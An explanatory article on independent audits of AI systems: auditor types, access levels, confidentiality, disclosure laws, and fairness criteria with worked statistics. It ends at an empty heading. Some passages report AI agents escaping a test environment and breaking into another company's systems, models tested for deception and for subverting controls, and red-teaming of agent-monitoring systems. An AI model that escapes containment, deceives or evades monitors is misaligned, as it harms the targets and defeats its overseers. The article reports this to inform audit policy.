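# Independent audits of AI systems and the place of the regulator

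## What an algorithmic audit is and why it is proposed

An algorithmic audit examines an AI or other automated system, or the organisation running it, and ends in a report. The auditor checks the system against a legal rule, a technical standard or a claim the organisation has made about it. An independent auditor comes from outside the organisation and is free of its control, even if the organisation pays the fee. Audits can cover anything from software that sorts job applications to the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

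Governments have begun to write such audits into law. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws creating a state register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, describes other proposals, ranging from audits of particular uses to government approval of a system before its release.

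### The information gap

The argument for audits starts from unequal knowledge about algorithmic systems. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, described the problem in *Auditing algorithms* (2022). A system's developers know most about how it works and performs. A firm that buys and deploys the system knows less than they do, but more than its customers, other affected people and the regulator. Regulators commonly know less than the firms they supervise, but the complexity of algorithmic systems makes the gap much larger. The gap can also exist within a single company, between the team that built a system and the team that manages it.

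The DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* reports on two workshops with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. Some buyers could not understand the performance figures that vendors gave them, and procurement teams had asked questions as basic as "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Vendors found it hard to inform buyers without revealing commercial secrets, and some worried that competitors picked whichever metric made their product look good. Workshops of this size can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

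People affected by an AI system may not know it exists. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that the public learned only in 2018 that New Orleans police had been using predictive software from Palantir to decide where to send officers. Palantir had donated the software, so the deal bypassed the city's usual purchasing rules.

Developers of general-purpose models also withhold a good deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None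 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test material, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without the ability being tested. The average in 2024 was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, the criteria and the set of companies changed in 2025.

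The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, pointed out in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) that people with poor information about an AI system may trust it when they shouldn't and come to harm, or distrust it when they could trust it and lose the benefit. Poor information also puts careful developers at a disadvantage. They spend more on safety than careless ones, but both can make the same claims, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have little reason to pay the careful ones more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this adverse selection and expect audits to counter it by showing buyers the difference. They concede that much of the benefit depends on wide participation, because if only some developers submit to audits, those developers bear costs that their rivals avoid.

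### Auditor, auditee and reader

Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem. Investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves, and the company has an interest in making its finances look good, so an independent accountant examines the accounts and gives an opinion that investors can rely on. The CDEI adopted this model in December 2021. It used the accountants' term "assurance", which means giving people who cannot check a claim themselves justified confidence that it is true. It also adopted accounting's five elements of an assurance engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject that the auditor can examine consistently, suitable criteria, enough relevant evidence, and a conclusion.

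The three parties to an audit are the auditee, who answers for the system; the auditor; and the readers who rely on the report. One of the DRCF's examples is a supermarket chain that uses facial recognition to estimate the age of customers buying restricted products. The managers want to know whether the software picks out the customers who need an age check, and whether it discriminates in a way that would breach the Equality Act 2010. Shoppers want to know whether it will treat them fairly. A careless manager might accept a single accuracy figure, but it could be useless to shoppers because a good average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group.

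The same firm can be the reader of one audit report and the subject of another. In the CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), a developer has to assure the organisation that buys its system, and an organisation that deploys such a system has to assure the job applicant whose CV the system sifts. The table lists the needs that the CDEI, the DRCF, and Brundage and colleagues attribute to different readers.

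| Reader | What the reader wants to know |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Where the system fails, so that they can improve it |
| Managers of a deploying firm | Whether the system works as the vendor claims and keeps the firm within the law |
| Affected people | Enough about the system's part in a decision to exercise their rights |
| Regulators | Whether the whole process, including any human review, complies with the law |
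| Investors and insurers | Whether the promised safeguards exist and how large the risks are |

One document will rarely suit everyone who reads an audit's findings. The DRCF suggested that the public might get a summary while the firm or the regulator keeps the detail.

The UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the DRCF in July 2020, and the financial regulator joined in April 2021. Its members increasingly had to judge whether algorithmic systems led to unlawful outcomes, and in 2021 they set up a joint project on algorithms. They interviewed 14 experts and held workshops. On 28 April 2022 they published the discussion paper *Auditing algorithms* and asked for views on what role regulators should play. The paper and a companion paper on the benefits and harms of algorithms drew 31 responses.

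When it announced the project, the DRCF (2022) gave auditing two purposes, documenting risks and assuring others that a system "behaves and is governed as intended". An auditor who documents risks in the supermarket's software looks for whatever might go wrong, such as poor lighting or a group of faces that the software misjudges, and does not need a standard for passing. An auditor who gives assurance tests a definite claim, such as that error rates do not differ between ethnic groups by more than a stated amount. That requires agreed criteria, and in the DRCF's view an audit without them can provide only advice. A reader who mistakes one kind of report for the other will be misled, because a short list of risks may mean that the system is sound or that the auditor did not look thoroughly.

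### How an audit differs from other checks

The DRCF used "audit" broadly, to include work by a firm's own staff and by regulators. Many later writers use it more narrowly. Brundage and colleagues count a review of a leading AI company as an audit only if a third party conducts it with deep access to non-public information. They found that no review had yet met these conditions at the end of 2025, although a few came close.

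Internal testing lacks the independence of an audit. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" may be the better word when a product team checks its own system. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in relying on internal testing: developers do not fully understand the risks of what they build, and they have a commercial reason to declare it ready. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite tests by British and American government institutes that found problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But an independent auditor is not necessarily well informed. Most outside evaluators of leading AI models get the same access as ordinary users, while the developer's staff can see everything.

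An organisation uses an impact assessment to forecast how a system might affect people's rights, safety or privacy, usually before deployment. The Canadian government requires its departments to complete a questionnaire, with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, to determine the impact level of an automated decision system. An auditor can later check whether the department answered truthfully and whether its mitigations work.

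Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets given criteria. An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate, but many audits produce only findings.

In a regulatory inspection, a public authority uses its legal powers to examine a firm. The Australian competition authority, for example, inspected the algorithms of the hotel comparison site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions. Such an authority can often compel a firm to hand over data and can act on what it finds. A private auditor usually depends on the firm's cooperation, and, as Diakopoulos stresses, somebody else has to act on the information the auditor produces.

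### Three audits of one system

Auditors can study the organisation around a system, the system's effects, or its construction. The DRCF calls these governance, empirical and technical audits, and illustrates them with a system that helps a platform moderate hate speech.

In a governance audit, the auditor reads the platform's moderation policy and compares its definition of hate speech with the legal one. The auditor then works out which posts the software deletes by itself and which it passes to a human moderator. Documents alone will not show whether the moderators exercise any judgement, so the auditor also needs records of their decisions to see whether they ever overrule the software.

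An auditor can carry out an empirical audit without the platform's code by setting up simulated users, known as sock puppets, to post material that is plainly hateful, plainly harmless or ambiguous. The auditor then compares what the system removes with what it should remove. This can reveal both hateful posts that the system missed and harmless posts that it removed by mistake.

A technical audit does require access to the system's internals. The auditor examines the training data, the performance measures, and the optimisation criterion, which is the quantity the model is trained to maximise or minimise. The criterion can explain much of the model's behaviour. For example, if a content moderation model is penalised much more heavily for missing a hateful post than for deleting a harmless one, it will tend to delete too much.

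Suppose the sock puppets in an empirical audit show that the system deletes harmless posts in one dialect far more often than in others. The empirical audit generally cannot explain why. A technical audit might trace the errors to training data with very few harmless examples in that dialect. A governance audit might show that the errors went unnoticed because no one reviews automatic deletions. A platform with excellent paperwork could pass a governance audit while its software kept making the same mistakes, which is why some people the DRCF consulted thought auditors were paying too much attention to documents.

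A system may not need all three kinds of audit. A technical audit takes time and money, and the DRCF thought a deep one might be justified for medical screening but unnecessary in most contexts. It suggested that regulators could start with an empirical audit. The UK competition regulator used all three kinds in its investigation of Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace third-party cookies in the Chrome browser. The investigation included a trustee to check Google's internal processes, experiments to measure effects on publishers' revenue, and functional tests of the new software.

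### Disclosure and approval before sale

The DRCF named two other ways to narrow the information gap. A law can require firms to publish information about their systems, or it can keep a system off the market until a reviewer finds that it meets detailed standards.

Compulsory disclosure suits facts that are simple, safe to publish and useful to the reader without further analysis. A public notice, for example, could have told the people of New Orleans that their police used predictive software, without an audit. The low scores in the transparency index support disclosure laws at least as strongly as they support audits. Wan and colleagues raise the question of policy intervention because they do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

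Publication works less well for information that is confidential, hard to interpret or open to abuse. Several respondents to the DRCF's call for views warned that if platforms exposed their source code, malicious users could game the algorithms and spread more harmful content. Others doubted that publishing more information in more detail would make anything clearer to the public. A published statement may also be false. An auditor can examine the confidential material, test the statement and publish only the conclusion, but readers then have to trust the auditor because they never see the evidence.

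Approval before sale makes most sense when a failure would be serious and irreversible and the regulator can specify in advance what a safe product looks like. Medicines are the standard example. Brundage and colleagues note that approval before marketing became mandatory for drugs only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people, and that the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to further requirements on efficacy.

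AI systems fit this model less well. A drug keeps its composition after approval, whereas firms retrain some models weekly or daily, and the DRCF cautioned that earlier test results may not hold after retraining. Audits face the same problem, but auditors can repeat their tests. Many areas also lack standards. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts agree little on the key risks or how they might arise. Repeated audits therefore seem better suited to systems that change often and whose uses are hard to foresee, while prior approval seems better suited to narrow, high-stakes products such as medical devices. The most capable general-purpose models are a harder case because they change quickly and have unpredictable uses, yet an audit after release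 may come too late to prevent the worst harm. Lawmakers can also combine the methods by making an independent audit a condition of approval or by having auditors verify what firms must disclose.

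## Who audits AI systems and what they are allowed to see

An auditor's findings depend on what the auditor could examine, which depends on who the auditor is. A company's staff can read internal files that an academic will never see, but the academic is free to publish. The table gives the usual position of six kinds of auditor, though individual arrangements differ.

| Auditor | Who starts the audit | Who pays | What the auditor can usually see | Who gets the result | What the auditor tends to miss |
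|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The firm | The firm | Potentially everything | Managers | Problems the firm does not expect or would rather not find |
| Paid outside firm | The auditee, sometimes because a law requires it | The auditee | Whatever the contract allows | The auditee, which may publish a summary | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Usually the developer, by invitation | Donors, sometimes the developer | The model, sometimes with internal information | The developer first, then the public | Internal uses of models and company practices |
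| Government institute | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | The model before release, sometimes internal documents | The developer and the government | Developers that do not volunteer |
| Regulator | The regulator | The public or the regulated industry | Whatever its legal powers reach | The firm, and the public if the regulator acts | Harms it lacks the staff to look for |
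| Uninvited academic, journalist or campaigner | The auditor | Universities, newsrooms or donors | What users see | The public | Causes inside the system |

### The auditors

Internal teams have the most access and the least independence. Financial firms routinely audit their own statistical models, but the DRCF noted that the firms built these checks for models that stay fixed, whereas machine learning models often change after deployment. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams in AI companies to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

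Paid outside auditors include large accountancies and consultancies, which compete with start-ups that specialise in a single issue such as explainability. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes them all as "second-party" auditors because they work under contract to the developer, although many writers call any outside auditor a third party. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital will shape this market.

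An audit contract can exclude the feature that worries people. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the audit firm ORCAA and then reported that the audit had found no bias. According to press accounts that the DRCF cites, the two had agreed to examine only one use of the software, so the audit did not cover assessments that used facial analysis. Pymetrics, which also sells hiring software, worked with researchers at Northeastern University who made sure they could report publicly. They found that the software met the fairness guarantees Pymetrics had made, although it was not entirely free of bias.

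Nonprofit evaluators mostly study the general-purpose models of leading developers. One such evaluator, METR, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

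*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some of these evaluators have drawn political attacks for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Other critics question the evaluators' independence from AI developers, partly because an evaluator may want a developer to invite it back.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release under voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues report that a few of these collaborations have gone beyond ordinary access and included chains of thought and internal documents. They doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because public agencies struggle to hire and retain specialists and to keep up with a fast-changing technology. Public funding also does not guarantee that results will be made public. The Information's *Trump Administration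 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House withheld key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information.

Regulators can compel access in an investigation, but people the DRCF consulted doubted that regulators could investigate every alleged harm. Much of the work therefore falls to uninvited outsiders, who choose their own questions and need no approval to publish their findings. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and see what the app would recommend to each. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, paid a panel of people to share what Facebook showed them. The DRCF also cites a count of 62 English-language audits by academics, most of which examined only a system's outputs.

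### The steps of access

An auditor can use a chatbot's public interface to test whether the chatbot panders to its users' politics, by posing as a conservative in one conversation and a liberal in the next and comparing the replies. This method tests the product that people use, including any filters around the model. But it is slow, and invented users only approximate real ones, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) points out.

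A programming interface, or API, lets the auditor's software question the model, so the auditor can run thousands of paired conversations that differ only in the user's stated politics. Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each word, which can reveal a slight political bias that isn't visible in the finished reply.

"Black-box" access means access to only a system's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit of an AI system needs at least this level of access because it provides direct evidence about the system, whereas documents may describe the system inaccurately.

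*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why an auditor may need more than the ability to question a model and read its replies. A finite number of questions can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. Ordinary test sets easily miss rare failures. If no harmful reply appears, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is harmless or a filter blocked its harmful replies. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

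The next step is "white-box" access to the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). In the chatbot example, the auditor could train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics in a form the model could act on. Casper and colleagues consider such a failure stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of balanced replies.

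Internal access also makes it easier to attack a model. The auditor can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use them to find an input that makes the model fail. Without gradients, the auditor has to search by trial and error or borrow attacks that worked on another model. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can restore abilities that the developer tried to remove, which shows what a thief or a determined customer might get out of the model. With "grey-box" access, the auditor sees only some of the internal information.

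Training data can help explain where a fault came from. A model might pander to users because human raters rewarded replies they agreed with, and an unrepresentative group of raters could build in other biases. Researchers have found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, in widely used public datasets whose compilers had overlooked it. An auditor with the training data can also check whether it contains the test questions.

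Casper and colleagues call access to company documents and staff "outside-the-box" access. Auditors can learn from internal test results where the developer has already looked, and from design records which shortcuts it took. They also need to know which systems exist, because a developer may run research models, customised versions for particular clients and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the flagship model can be accurate and still miss the developer's riskiest system, an error that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

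Firms do not always keep the records an auditor needs. The DRCF heard of some that had downloaded open-source code, added their own data and kept no proper record of where the code came from. Even an auditor with the complete code may not learn much from it, because individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of a platform works, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Interviewing several teams may be more informative.

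These steps do not form a strict ladder. A firm can open its files without sharing the model's weights, or the reverse.

### How much deeper access helps

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each of these resources adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. For each of three audit tasks, they varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could make and how large the probe was.

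The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. A larger probe reduced the estimate's average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

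In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest from manipulated answers. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they used. Access to the model's raw score raised the probes' results by 0.08 on average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05.

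The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer raised its score by 0.13 on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. But the probes did poorly on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to chance.

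The exact figures will not carry over to commercial systems, because the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and better audit methods might do more with the same resources, but the general pattern is still useful. An outsider who is allowed many queries can audit a hiring tool for unequal outcomes quite well. An auditor who suspects the firm of tampering with the answers needs to see inside the model. Even when the auditor has full access, a lie detector that works in the laboratory may be unreliable on a model that lies for a different reason.

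### What leading developers allow

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading models still had only black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that developers also typically give them little technical information or time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so the paper proposes a set of access levels.

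An inquiry in 2026 showed how narrow access can be even after a serious incident. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

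In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised a much broader arrangement, in which "embedded" evaluators would work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made its pledge on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.

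These projects go well beyond querying a finished model, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted without compulsion, but agrees that the pilot falls well short of the pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project. The limits might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did.

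Deep access can nonetheless produce useful findings. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports gaps that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found during three weeks of testing with deep access.

### Why firms refuse, and what auditors offer in return

Firms give three main reasons for limiting access: trade secrets, security and privacy. An auditor who learns how a model was trained could take the method to a competitor. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Training data and user logs may contain personal information. Even API access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that users can extract training data through an API or train a rival model on its outputs. Outside evaluators also take up the developer's staff time.

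*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of AI developers, recommends giving assessors the minimum information they need, protecting training data and weights, and requiring assessors to show they can handle secrets before they receive any. Google went further when it lobbied the EU in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues give that argument some support for fairness audits, but little for detecting manipulation.

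The risk of leaks is real, but some firms also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. People who spoke to the DRCF complained that companies invoked trade secrets to block audits. They also said a company may open its systems more readily when it alone will receive the report. This suggests that leaks are not the only concern, since the auditor sees the same secrets whoever reads the report.

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce the danger. The technical method is an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on a model's internals but not copy its weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then send the tests to the developer to run on the real ones. Such interfaces need careful design, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from other quantities the interface returns.

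The physical method is a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports discussions about having AI company employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second rule would protect secrets, but it would shrink an already small pool of experts and make developers harder to compare.

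The legal method is a confidentiality contract, like those that financial auditors sign. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors under such contracts need not pose a greater risk than employees, and may pose less, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. They concede that, without legal support, companies may find it harder to enforce the rules on auditors than on their own staff.

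Firms can combine these methods and open a system in stages. The auditor can start with documents and an API, and see the internals only if the early results justify it. Alternatively, the firm can show the most sensitive material only to a few cleared members of the audit team. This reduces exposure, but it works badly if the firm alone decides when the auditor may go further. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else settles the dispute.

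Confidentiality terms can hide an audit's findings as well as a company's secrets. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warned of this, drawing on the record of audits in other fields. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The dispute is hard to settle because the details that make a model risky may be the same ones a competitor wants.

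The DRCF sensibly suggested that a non-disclosure agreement could cover the data auditors inspect but leave them free to discuss everything else about the audit. Apollo Research secured part of this freedom from OpenAI, namely the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers need at least this information to judge whether an auditor who found nothing was able to look.

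### Research without permission

Uninvited auditors need no contract, but they run legal risks. Many use software to collect information from web pages automatically (scraping) or create test accounts under false identities. Both practices may breach a platform's terms of use. Researchers told the DRCF that UK law on scraping was unclear and that they could face legal action for using fake accounts. New York University researchers studying political disinformation on Facebook received legal threats in 2020 and lost their accounts in 2021 for scraping data.

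Scraping is also fragile. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that each platform needs its own tool, which a small, innocent change to the page layout can break. Auditors can avoid inventing users by asking volunteers to share what they see through a browser extension, but as of 2021 researchers had shown this to work only on desktop computers, which leaves out what people see on their phones.

One proposed solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow set conditions. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to adopt such rules, but only for auditors who follow established good practice, so that the protection does not excuse carelessness or leave victims of real harm without a remedy. The New York University case shows that immunity from lawsuits would not be enough, because a platform can stop a study by closing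 the researchers' accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed letting the online safety regulator penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants internal data applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that the data will be safe and promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures that platforms take against them.

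If the regulator approves the request, the platform has 15 days to ask for a change on the ground that it lacks the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides, so the firm does not have the final say over what stays secret. Researchers cannot use this procedure to study a bank's credit model or an employer's hiring software, and journalists can use it to obtain internal data only if they meet the conditions for researchers. A separate provision covers data already public on the platform and is open to researchers at nonprofit bodies as well as universities.

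### What auditors report about their field

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, made the first broad survey of the people who audit AI systems. They listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, received 152 responses to an anonymous questionnaire and interviewed 10 leading practitioners. They recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, that those audited disclose the main findings, and that the people most at risk of harm take part. They also called for formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation.

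The survey is good evidence of the obstacles auditors face, but weaker evidence that audits should be compulsory, since auditors stand to gain from such a rule. It also predates the release of ChatGPT, when audits mostly covered systems that sort, score or recommend.

Brundage and colleagues reviewed published practice for the later general-purpose models up to December 2025, but did not poll auditors. They found that developers sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often don't explain how the evaluators worked. Most assessments covered a model at a single moment, and developers frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Few assessments covered how the company manages risk. The two studies differ too much in method to show a trend, but access was a central difficulty for auditors in both periods.

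## What an audit measures a system against

An auditor with access to a system can find out how it behaves, but needs criteria to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable. In 2022 the DRCF found few specific rules for auditing algorithms outside highly regulated fields such as health and aviation.

Its view that an audit without agreed standards can provide only advice is slightly too strong. The accountants' model of assurance calls for suitable criteria, which don't have to be commonly agreed. Readers of the Pymetrics audit, for example, could rely on the result, but only as a check against the company's own fairness guarantees. An auditor also doesn't need an agreed standard to report a plain failure, such as a moderation system that deletes harmless posts in one dialect.

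An agreed standard matters most when the auditor's conclusion is favourable. If every vendor writes its own promises, a buyer cannot compare two products that both passed, and a vendor can limit its promises to what it already knows it can deliver. Without an agreed standard, an auditor can give assurance about a specific claim, but not about whether a system is fair or safe in general.

### Standards for building, auditing and performance

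The DRCF distinguished standards for building a system, for auditing it and for its performance. For a hiring tool, a building standard might require training data that represent the people who will apply. An auditing standard might require the auditor to run fresh applications through the tool and compare the results for different groups. A performance standard would define how large a difference counts as bias.

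An auditor who has an auditing standard but no performance standard can produce a reliable number, but cannot say whether the tool passes. If there is only a performance standard, two auditors may measure the same tool differently and reach different verdicts. Standards for how a tool is built are often the easiest to check, because much of the evidence is in documents, but a developer can follow one and still produce a biased tool.

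### Turning a legal duty into a test

Laws against discrimination rarely set a number that an auditor can test a system against. The DRCF suggested that regulators could help standards bodies turn legal requirements into testable criteria. Auditors would then know what to check, and new audit firms would find it easier to enter the market. The DRCF also warned that some requirements may be impossible or inappropriate to reduce to a test.

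A duty not to disadvantage women unjustifiably in hiring, for example, is testable only once someone has chosen the outcome to measure, the groups to compare, the period, the statistic and the threshold. A common statistic is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. New York City's law on hiring tools uses it. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method works against one group (adverse impact).

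Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women:

impact ratio = (40/200) / (60/200) = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

The observed ratio is below 0.80, but some of the difference could be due to chance. To find out how much, the auditor can treat the 400 applicants as a sample of all those the tool might assess. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.178

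Dividing and multiplying 0.67 by e^(1.96 × 0.178), or about 1.42, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.94. The interval excludes 1, so the auditor has fairly good evidence that the tool selects women at a lower rate than men. But it includes 0.80, so the auditor cannot tell from these data whether the true ratio is below the guideline.

Whether the tool fails therefore depends on the wording of the criterion. It fails if the criterion is the observed ratio among these applicants. The criterion could instead require the auditor to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio is below 0.80, or require the vendor to show with the same confidence that it is at least 0.80. The evidence is too weak for either. So whoever writes the criterion also decides who bears the risk of a small sample. At the same selection rates, the auditor would need about 730 men and 730 women before the whole confidence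 interval fell below 0.80.

A careful auditor would report the counts, the ratio and the interval, and would say that the observed ratio is below the guideline but that the sample leaves the true ratio uncertain. The auditor should not say that the employer broke the law, because the ratio does not show whether the selection method was justified. Both American and British law allow an employer to defend a method that disadvantages one group if the employer can justify it, for example because it tests a skill the job requires.

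A tool with a good ratio can also treat people unlawfully. It could select equal shares of men and women while rejecting the best-qualified women, or disadvantage disabled applicants whose disability nobody recorded. The DRCF also noted that courts sometimes make the final decision on compliance, so following a regulator's guidance makes a firm more likely to be within the law but does not guarantee it.

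### When two definitions of fairness conflict

The choice of statistic can reverse an audit's conclusion even when the sample is large. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people, after comparing the tool's predictions for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of those who were Black as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of those who were white.

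Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same thing for Black and white people. In each group, about six in ten people with that rating went on to reoffend. ProPublica had measured how often the tool wrongly flagged people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe measured how often a flag was right.

Both measures are reasonable, and an invented example shows how they can disagree.

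| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

By Northpointe's measure, the tool treats the two groups alike. By ProPublica's measure, a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The numbers follow from a general relation:

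f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here f is the share of non-reoffenders flagged, p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. In the example, v and c are both 60% in each group. The groups differ only in p, so f has to be higher in the group that reoffends more. When v and c are equal across groups, f differs unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

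Better access or a larger sample will not remove this conflict. Someone has to decide which error matters more, and the answer may depend on whether a judge uses the score to refuse bail or to offer help with housing. The data may also be skewed, because courts usually learn of reoffending through arrests, and police may watch one group more closely than another. A criterion that requires only that a tool be "unbiased" leaves these choices to the auditor. Worse, it lets a vendor choose the definition after seeing which one gives the better result.

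### How scope can make a report reassuring

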